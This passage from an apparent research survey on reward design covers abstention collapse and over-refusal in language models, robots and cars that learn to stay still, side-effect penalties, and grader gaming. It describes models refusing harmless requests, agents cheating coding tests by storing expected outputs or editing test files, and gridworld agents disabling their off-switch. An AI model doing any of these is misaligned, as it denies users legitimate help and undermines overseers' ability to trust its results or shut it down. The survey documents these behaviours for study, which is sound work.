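The larger model started out more cautious and answered only 51 percent of the easy questions when it could abstain. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it recovered to a median of 1.0. The theory predicts this late recovery, as the few remaining answers gradually shift towards questions that earn points. But the average probability was only 0.65, so the model still refused many easy questions, and this was a single run.

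### Reporting confidence and deciding later

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha\,Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward changes with *c* at the rate 2(*p* − *c*), so it is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right. This gradient doesn't vanish when the report is too low. After training, the operator shows only the answers whose confidence exceeds Chow's threshold, and can change λ without retraining.

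The correctness term *αY* prevents a different exploit. Without it, a model that accurately reports its probability *p* of being correct receives an average reward of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.79 when *p* is 0.3 and 1 when *p* is 0, so the model could raise its reward by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. Setting α above 1 ensures that greater accuracy increases the average reward at every level of confidence. The experiments used α = 2.

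In simulations with λ = 4.5, models trained to abstain answered no questions after 10,000 steps. When the confidence signal was strong, the best policy answered 46.9 percent of questions and the confidence method answered 44.2 percent. With the smaller language model, the confidence method raised coverage from 47 percent to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. But its Brier error fell only from 0.27 to 0.22, and always reporting 50 percent confidence would give 0.25. In its single run, the larger model reached 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy, with a Brier error of 0.05.

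These results come from one family of models, tested on short factual questions and trained on mixes that the researchers built to meet the conditions for collapse. The researchers did not test refusals written in free text, without a fixed symbol at the start. They read the model's confidence from its internal state with a small added component, so the results don't show whether a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

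*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also adds abstention after training, but lets the model abstain partway through an answer. A small network reads the model's internal state at each token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. Generation stops if the estimate falls below a chosen value. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16 percent of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90 percent of the problems, it was right on 64 percent of the rest, compared with 34 percent for the baseline methods. Unlike the confidence method, this one also saves the computation needed to finish answers that are likely to be wrong.

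### Methods that avoided runaway refusal

Other researchers have trained models to abstain without a collapse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with λ = 1 on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents went from 43.5 to 19.4 percent wrong answers and from 48.8 to 56.6 percent right answers, and it abstained on the remaining 24 percent. When Wei and colleagues scored abstention the same as a wrong answer, the model was right more often, at 60.3 percent, but it almost never abstained and was wrong 39.5 percent of the time.

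Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a* points, answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability *p* of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The model abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of questions, and wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 percent. They conclude that a reward of zero is best, but their measure of truthfulness is right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same formula as the reward with *a* = 0. A designer who considers errors more harmful could reasonably prefer 0.5.

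*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question. It computes advantages from the same rewards, then adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of every abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the adjustment raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.63 and leaves the advantages of the other responses unchanged. Changing the reward instead also shifted the group's average, which weakened the signal from rare right answers to hard questions and lowered accuracy from 67.1 to 66.3 percent.

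The adjustment is positive when *p̂* is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so it strengthens the existing incentive on each side without moving the threshold. The measured benefit was small. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is close to what chance would produce.

A third method addresses a collapse that its designers observed themselves. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Right answers earned 1 point, wrong answers earned 0, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results with and without prior training on 5,000 worked examples.

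| Prior training | Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Right among those answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 50.0 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| No | Set per question | 45.9 | 24.6 | 59.1 |
| Yes | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Yes | 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| Yes | Set per question | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |

A reward of 0.05 makes abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of a right answer is below 5 percent. The agent that earned nothing for abstaining was right about half the time, yet the agent without prior training abstained on nearly everything when given this reward. Group normalisation is a likely cause, because it removes the effect of the abstention reward's size when every other response in the group is wrong. An agent that has not yet learned to search probably produces many such groups. The agent with prior training didn't collapse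 into abstaining even with a reward of 0.2, which fits this explanation.

AWA-RL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, first measures how often a trained model that never abstains gets each question right. Abstaining then earns $1 - p^\gamma$, where *p* is that success rate, with a minimum of 0.05, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Answering is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.5 if γ = 1, and above about 0.25 if γ = 0.2, the value used in the table. A second term lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than these success rates predict, and raises it when the agent abstains less often. This directly counteracts a collapse into refusing everything, because the reward for abstaining approaches −1 as the agent nears that point.

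Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a less predictable effect. When they made up 30 percent of the data, the agent without prior training abstained on 52.2 percent of test questions, while the agent with prior training abstained on 1.8 percent.

Che and colleagues consider the success of TruthRL and TIAR consistent with their theory. Both methods use λ = 1, so group normalisation leaves the intended threshold unchanged. They also suggest that the training data may not have met the condition that answering every question loses points. This is plausible for the Llama model with retrieved documents, which was right more often than wrong when it answered nearly every question.

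It is less convincing for the results without retrieval. The Llama model that almost never abstained was right on 42.8 percent of CRAG questions and wrong on 57.2 percent, so answering everything lost points even at λ = 1. TruthRL's model still answered 55 percent of the questions and was right on 38.7 percent of all questions. Unless the training questions were much easier than the test questions, something else prevented a collapse. These models wrote their refusals in free text, so whether they answered may not have depended on one limited signal, as the theory requires. An experiment that changed only the form of the refusal would help settle this.

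### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some questions that it could answer. It may then also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program.

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect harmless prompts that look suspicious and count how many the model refuses, usually using another model to identify the refusals. They also need to measure unsafe answers to harmful prompts, because a model can get a perfect score on either measure alone by always answering or always refusing.

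The refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used harmless requests written in the style of attacks, with role-play or hypothetical framings, and an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5 percent of the time. The rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower. The model refused particular prompts consistently. In four attempts at each prompt, it refused 9 percent of the prompts every time, but it would have done so for fewer than one in a thousand if refusals had been equally likely on every prompt.

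One possible cause of over-refusal is the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models learn to associate refusal with cues in harmful prompts, including cues that are harmless in themselves. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data still left strong over-refusal, but adding harmless prompts with the same cues reduced it and gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

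The reward can also cause over-refusal. If responses to harmful prompts are rewarded only for safety, a refusal always earns the full reward, and the model can start refusing harmless prompts too because the same network handles both. To stop the model from refusing everything, Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts and reward helpfulness on the harmless ones.

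Their own method shows how a reward for one kind of prompt can affect responses to another. They wanted the model to consider harmful readings of a request before giving a safe answer, so that it could tell harmful requests from merely suspicious ones. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning and safety in the final answer. When they added the two scores and applied the total to the whole response, the reasoning became more harmful than the task needed, even on ordinary instructions, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They then applied each score only to its own part. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size. But its reasoning can contain harmful material, so an operator would have to hide it from users.

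### Scoring the output instead of the refusal

OpenAI changed the question that the reward answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. The model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework material when the request was neutrally worded, but refused a more suspicious request for the same information. The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response itself:

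$$R = h\,s$$

The safety score *s* is 1 for a response that follows the content policy and 0 for a serious violation, with values in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1, counts direct help with the request and indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Multiplying the safety score *s* by the helpfulness score *h* stops the model from collecting points for safety alone. If a bare refusal scores *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, it would earn 1.1 under a sum but only 0.1 under the product. However, the product can encourage the model to risk an unsafe answer, because a serious violation earns zero, hardly less than the bare refusal. A detailed answer with *h* = 0.9 that the grader judged safe only 15 percent of the time would earn 0.135 on average, more than the refusal. The credit for indirect help reduces this risk. A refusal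 with useful alternatives that scores *h* = 0.5 would earn 0.5, more than the detailed answer's average.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with the new method was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining violations were less severe. A comparison of GPT-5 with o3 gave similar results, although those models differed in many other ways. The experiments tested the whole method, which also included new worked examples of partial answers, so they don't show how much the product of the rewards contributed. The helpfulness scores covered only safe responses, and a higher average doesn't measure how often the model still refused harmless requests.

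Later methods use separate rules for harmful and harmless prompts. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, the reward combines safety, usefulness and honesty, and includes a minimum that stops a high safety score from dominating, so the model gains less from safe but useless refusals. Taking the lower of two scores failed in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where short correct answers were very rare at the start. A minimum has a better chance here because most models can already give safe and useful answers to harmless requests.

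*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards the model for recognising in its reasoning that a prompt is harmless, and for giving a final answer consistent with that judgement. The model therefore can't earn full reward by calling a request harmless and then refusing it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in research from bare refusals to safe and informative responses, but its own method adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. It can therefore make mistaken refusals more useful, but not less frequent.

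## Inaction in robots, vehicles and agents penalised for side effects

A self-driving car can avoid every penalty for crashing by staying parked, much as a language model can avoid every penalty for errors by declining to answer. Sometimes inaction earns the highest reward, and the designers have to change the reward to get the agent to act. In other cases another policy would earn more, but training settles on inaction before finding it.

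### The parked car

Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns zero. If *p* is the chance of a crash, driving earns on average

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

Driving earns a positive average reward only when *p*, the chance of a crash, is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A car that crashes on 1 percent of its trips earns an average of 8.9 points per trip, so the best policy is to drive. But a beginner that crashes on 30 percent loses an average of 23 points per trip. Training therefore makes the beginner drive less, which gives it less chance to learn to drive well, so it learns to stay parked instead.

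Cutting the crash penalty to 20 points would let this beginner earn an average of 1 point per trip and keep practising. But driving would then score higher than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in three, which is far too lenient for a finished product.

### Crash penalties in published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found even more lenient penalties in published research. It reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for a reward function. Four identify definite faults: bonuses for how the car drives rather than for results, a ranking of trips that people would reject, an unacceptable tolerance of risk, and loopholes that trained policies exploit. The other four identify warning signs: missing considerations, double counting, tuning the reward by trial and error until the agent performs well,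 and an incomplete description of the task.

To check the ranking of trips, the paper compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nine papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. One of the seven, published with the driving simulator CARLA, pays a point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns 501 points and parking earns none. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

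For the two rewards that scored parking higher than a guaranteed crash, the paper calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally. One reward, for turning at an intersection, gives 1 point for success and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful turn earns 0.8 points after the time charge, and waiting until the time limit loses 1 point. Driving therefore scores higher than waiting unless the car crashes on more than 16.5 percent of its attempts, which is one collision per 0.11 kilometres. For the other reward, used for driving among pedestrians, the two score equally at one collision per 1.02 kilometres. Under that reward, driving still scores higher than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

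These figures describe the rewards, not how often the trained cars crashed, and they depend on assumed speeds and routes. The two break-even figures come from routes of about 20 and 40 metres through difficult spots, where collisions per kilometre would be higher than on ordinary roads, though that difference would have to be very large to account for a factor of 2,000.

One argument for a low crash penalty is that a high one would leave the car stuck in a policy of not moving. According to the paper, designers can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In the example, the penalty could start at 20 and reach 100 once the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11.

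### Robots that stand still

Designers of walking robots already use such schedules. Their rewards usually include control costs, which are penalties for high torque, fast joints or jerky movement, and a robot can avoid most of these by standing still. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its four-legged robot could learn to ignore the reward for walking at the commanded speed and stand still instead. The remedy multiplies the penalties by a factor *k* that rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training:

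$$R = r_{\text{vel}} - k\, r_{\text{pen}}$$

The robot first learns to walk any way it can, and then to walk efficiently. The method follows *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), which trained another four-legged robot to run 25 percent faster than its previous record. A schedule like this can help only if walking still earns more reward than standing once the penalties reach full strength. Otherwise the robot would have an incentive to stop walking again as *k* approached 1.

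*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) changed the weight of a single reward term during training. Its robots could satisfy the terms for smooth motion and not turning by staying still, so the weight on turning started at 0.2 and rose to 0.4 after 200,000 steps.

The risk of falling can discourage a robot from moving, as a control cost can. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), robots trained from scratch tended to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams. The reward for matching the commanded speed shrank exponentially with the square of the error, so a robot far below that speed gained little by creeping forward and risked a fall. The designers added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command.

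Designers can also avoid inaction by keeping penalties small, but the penalties may then achieve little. According to *ECO* (2026), designers of walking robots often protect the main task by making energy penalties so weak that they barely reduce excessive torque.

A robot can also keep walking while holding most of its joints still. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid with penalties that a separate module adjusted between phases of training, for example by increasing the penalty on fast-moving joints. The policy moved mainly a few joints and held the rest nearly still. Joint acceleration was 26 to 32 percent lower than with three other training methods, but the robot stayed up for less time. In a longer run, acceleration was 59.5 percent lower than with a fourth method, but three repetitions from scratch gave a reduction of only 7.2 percent, which could be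 due to chance.

### Waiting, lingering and ending early

Penalties also affect when an agent acts. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot received its main reward for being at a target when an attempt ended. It also received penalties throughout the attempt, which were larger when it walked. Training gave less weight to later rewards and penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a penalty postponed by 100 steps counts for 37 percent as much. The robot learned to wait until the last moment, then sprint to the target. The designers added a penalty for stalling.

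If a reward function penalises only effort, never starting can be the best policy. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a system that searches for a good design and loses a point each time it runs a computationally intensive simulator. Without another reward term, it could get the maximum return of zero by never running the simulator and never finishing. An extra penalty removes this incentive by bringing the total for every unfinished attempt to −*L* − 1, where *L* is the largest number of simulator runs allowed. With *L* = 10, an attempt that succeeds after using all ten runs gets −10, while one that does nothing gets −11.

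A penalty for every step has the opposite fault, because an agent can avoid further penalties by ending the attempt early. Suppose the car in the parking example also loses a point per step, a trip takes 200 steps, and the time limit is 300 steps. Completing the trip now scores −190, staying parked scores −300, and crashing on the first step scores −101, so the best policy is to crash immediately.

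Adding a constant *b* to the reward for each step adds *bT* to the return of an attempt that lasts *T* steps. If every attempt has the same length, the ranking of policies does not change. If the agent can affect the length, a negative *b* favours stopping early and a positive *b* favours continuing. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tests for this bias, in which an agent can either keep moving between two states or end the attempt. Each step earns 1 point in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prefers to stop, or always prefers to continue, fails one of them.

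*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in agents that learned their reward from demonstrations. When the learned rewards were always positive, the agents ran to the time limit in every environment and never learned the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an attempt. Where agents could also end an attempt by failing, attempts were shorter but fewer succeeded.

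Designers of walking robots often add a survival bonus, a constant reward for each time step on which the robot has not fallen. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) mapped the returns of policies for balancing a pole. When the reward consisted only of penalties, letting the pole fall early was a local optimum: every small change to the policy made the return worse. Adding a survival bonus removed this local optimum. *HuMBLE* (2026) uses such a bonus for the same purpose and to keep the total reward positive.

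A survival bonus can in turn discourage a robot from finishing. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) gives its robot 0.5 points for each step it stays roughly upright. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, so arriving with 100 steps left forfeits 50 points, and the robot may linger nearby instead. The same fault kept Popov and colleagues' robot arm holding its brick. A large enough reward for finishing corrects it.

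Designers can add a survival bonus without meaning to. Fu and colleagues had a vision-language model rate a robot's gait from video and added the rating to the reward. The rating changed only once every 200,000 steps, so a score of 6 out of 10 added 0.05 points to every step until the next rating, however the robot moved. Fu and colleagues point out that such a term can change the policy's incentive to stay upright but cannot directly reward a better gait.

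### Early failures and strict limits

Mani, Mai and colleagues studied how early failures can stop an agent from exploring in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025). In one test, an agent had to cross an island in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, without entering the water. It could not choose to stay in place. After some early penalties, it assigned low values to every square, safe or not, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers gave it each square's distance from the water, it learned to reach the goal.

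Mani and colleagues also trained a simulated hand to turn a pen without dropping it, using the constrained method from Achiam and colleagues. Stricter limits on drops led to fewer drops but worse performance. With a limit of 0.01, or one drop per hundred attempts, the hand did not move. They used a limit of 0.1 for their main experiments because the hand learned nothing about the task with a limit of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the limit should be zero where any violation is unacceptable, because a higher one builds in an arbitrary level of risk. Both can be right, because an untrained policy may be unable to learn under the limit its designers want it to meet.

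As a remedy, Mani and colleagues propose a second network that learns from past attempts to predict how many steps the agent is from danger, and passes this prediction to the policy. In a driving simulator, adding this network to the constrained method raised the success rate from 8.8 to 47 percent and reduced the total collision cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997. The results varied widely across five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for the 47 percent success rate. The agent without the network also had more collisions, so excessive caution cannot fully explain its failures.

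### Penalising changes to the world

The penalties so far cover harms that the designers thought of. A robot told to cross a room quickly may still break a vase in its path if the reward doesn't mention vases. One response is to charge the agent for changing the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward *r*:

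$$R = r - w\,d(s, b)$$

Here *d* measures how far the current state *s* departs from a baseline state *b*, and *w* is the cost weight. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states. If reaching state *y* from state *x* takes *N* steps, define

$$\text{reach}(x,y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.90 and one that the agent can never reach scores zero. The penalty compares these scores across all states in the set *S*:

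$$d(s,b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\bigl(\text{reach}(b,y) - \text{reach}(s,y),\, 0\bigr)$$

An older measure, 1 − reach(*s*, *b*), depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one gridworld, the agent had to move a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. Neither push was fully reversible, so the older measure penalised them equally and the agent took the shortest route. Relative reachability penalised the push into the corner more, because it put more states out of reach, and the agent took the longer route.

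### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline can create new faults. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to block changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a dish of sushi moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer ate it, the starting state could not be restored, so the penalised agent took the sushi off the belt.

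A second option is to compare the world with the state that would exist if the agent had never done anything. This removes the reason to interfere, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty. The agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

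Relative reachability with the unsuitable baseline scored 0 in both tests, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the fault. An agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so the badly designed penalty produced worse behaviour than having no penalty.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. Each action is then penalised once, and undoing it later doesn't remove the penalty. To catch delayed damage, the method also compares how the actual and baseline situations would develop if the agent did nothing afterwards. With this baseline, relative reachability passed the sushi, vase and box tests. The baseline still depends on inaction being harmless. If a car on a winding road would crash when its driver did nothing, spilling coffee inside it adds no penalty,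 because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues chose *w* separately for each test, using a score, hidden from the agent, that measured the desired behaviour. Designers worried about unforeseen side effects would not have such a score.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by its effect on the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best discounted return the agent could expect under auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The reward is

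$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - w\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Breaking a machine interferes with many possible goals, so even a random sample of goals can reveal the damage. In the experiments, five random rewards were enough.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

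Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
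| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, no look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version of the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. Without look-ahead, the agent compared disabling the off switch now with waiting one step and disabling it then. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward for staying on, these two options differ by only 1 point, whereas comparing disabling the switch with an actual shutdown would give a difference of 250.

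An agent trained with this method can also fail to do its task, like the parked car. Reaching the goal ended the attempt, so the agent could earn no more auxiliary reward and every $Q_i$ fell to zero. The fraction in the formula then equals 1, and finishing a task worth 1 point earns 1 − *w*. At the default weight of 0.67 that leaves 0.33 points, but at any weight above 1 the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Someone must still judge when to stop lowering it, because at small weights the agent again pushed the crate into the corner.

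Both penalties are harder to compute in larger worlds. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means a million values for a world with 1,000 states. Attainable utility needs only one learned function for each auxiliary reward, which should make it easier to scale. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility by replacing the $Q_i$ with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting *w* while the agent operates, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee does not ensure that the agent does useful work, since an agent that does nothing may also satisfy it.

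## Gaming of the quality score

An agent can finish every task it attempts and still fail its users if the quality score *q* is wrong. That score comes from a grader, which may be a set of tests, a learned model or another language model. Every grader passes some bad work, and training rewards a policy for producing it.

### How graders err

Unit tests run a program on a fixed set of inputs and compare its results with the expected ones, so a program can pass by storing the expected results instead of computing them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets up programming problems in which an agent could do this or edit the test files.

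A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. It learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it can learn to score responses on something that often accompanies good answers, such as length, instead of on quality. Its scores are least reliable on responses unlike any in those comparisons.

An AI judge is a language model that grades work according to written instructions. Gabor and colleagues found their judge highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, while extra hidden tests helped only slightly. Unclear cases are harder to spot. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can check whether an agent used them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*,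 used past incidents to identify eight flaws that recur across benchmarks.

Selection alone can lead a policy to exploit a grader's errors. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses raises the score by about 3.5 of those standard deviations on average, but only half of that gain is an improvement in quality. Training repeats this selection thousands of times. It also moves the policy towards kinds of response that nobody tested the grader on, where the errors may be larger.

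A flaw does no harm if the policy never finds it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Getting models to learn to cheat on these problems through reinforcement learning was much harder than the researchers expected. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to apply a cheat learned on one problem to others.

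### The over-optimisation curve

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for the outputs.

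Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. When the policy wrote *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

With reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors reverse that rise. The first curve is a parabola. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers, and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't show when the peak has passed. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data allowed higher gold scores. But the gold model was also a learned model, so the curves measure how two models' scores diverge and are only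 indirect evidence of how humans would have judged the answers.

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* that later researchers reported over-optimisation in image generators and in training with a KL penalty. Their own study shows the effect of repairing a faulty score and then training on it again.

### Five exploits in a crystal generator

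Prakash and colleagues trained a neural network that designs crystals by choosing the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell. They wanted stable materials that were not already on record. They tried five versions of the reward, and each led to a different exploit.

| What the reward measured | What the policy produced | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| How little a structure moves as a simulation lowers its energy | Structures that hardly move but have implausible energies | Score energy instead |
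| Energy released when the elements combine | Tightly bound fluorides | Compare with competing materials |
| Energy relative to competitors, without limit | Lithium–oxygen compounds with impossibly low energies | No extra reward for beating all competitors |
| The same with the limit, plus a geometry term | Fluorine and oxygen compounds with few known competitors | Ignore structures with fewer than 12 reference materials |
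| The full reward, ignoring those structures | New packings of single elements | Lowest reward for single elements |

The second exploit arose because a compound can be tightly bound and still unstable if its atoms could form other materials with less energy. After 350 rounds of training, 91 percent of the structures contained fluorine, up from 14 percent. The median structure lay 1.08 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the hull, the lowest energy that known materials made of the same elements can reach.

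Later rewards therefore used the distance above the hull. That distance means little when the records contain few competing materials, because almost any structure then looks good. The policy drifted towards combinations of elements with few records, despite a KL penalty towards the original model. Prakash and colleagues then left these structures out of the update, reasoning that their scores were unreliable rather than wrong.

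This made the last exploit possible. A structure with few references could now neither gain nor lose anything, while training made poor structures elsewhere less likely. The probability those poor structures lost may have shifted to the ignored structures, whose share rose from 19 to 58 percent. Almost all of the increase came from single elements, such as magnesium atoms in a cubic arrangement.

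These packings also passed the benchmark Prakash and colleagues used to evaluate the generator. The benchmark counts structures that are metastable (at most 0.1 eV per atom above the hull), unique and novel. A repacked metal has nearly the same energy as the few recorded forms of that metal, and no recorded structure matches it exactly, so it passes all three checks without being a useful new material.

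The guard gives every single-element structure a reward of −1. For other structures with enough references, the final reward is

$$R = -1 + u\,(r_{\text{stab}} + r_{\text{new}} + 1) + 0.4\,r_{\text{div}}$$

The stability term $r_{\text{stab}}$ is 0 on or below the hull and loses one point for each eV per atom above it, down to −1. But a structure more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull gets −1, because such a value points to an error in the energy model. The novelty term $r_{\text{new}}$ is 1 for a structure that is both unique and novel and 0 for one that is neither. The factor *u* falls from 1 towards 0 when a group repeats the same composition, and $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards variety across the whole batch.

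The table gives the number of structures out of 2,500 that passed the benchmark. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Passed | Single elements | Passed, with at least 12 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 336 | 7 | 263 |
| No single-element guard | 939 | 502 | 344 |
| Lowest reward for all poorly documented structures | 841 | 1 | 811 |
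| Final reward | 1,138 | 4 | 871 |

The pass rate rose from 13.4 to 45.5 percent, and the final guard prevented the exploit in three repeated runs with an earlier version of the reward. A broader penalty on every poorly documented structure also prevented it. With the narrower guard, 297 more structures passed, but about four-fifths of these had too few references to confirm that they were stable.

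The reward and the benchmark share some measurements, so Prakash and colleagues checked a sample with slower quantum-mechanical calculations. These confirmed 20 of 22 stability claims for well-documented structures from the final model. But the share of structures that passed basic validity checks fell from 94 to 70 percent, and the number that were fully stable, unique and novel fell from eight to seven. The reward weights may explain the second result, because moving a structure from 0.1 eV per atom above the hull down to the hull earns 0.1 points, while novelty earns up to one point.

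### Models that respond to beliefs about the grader

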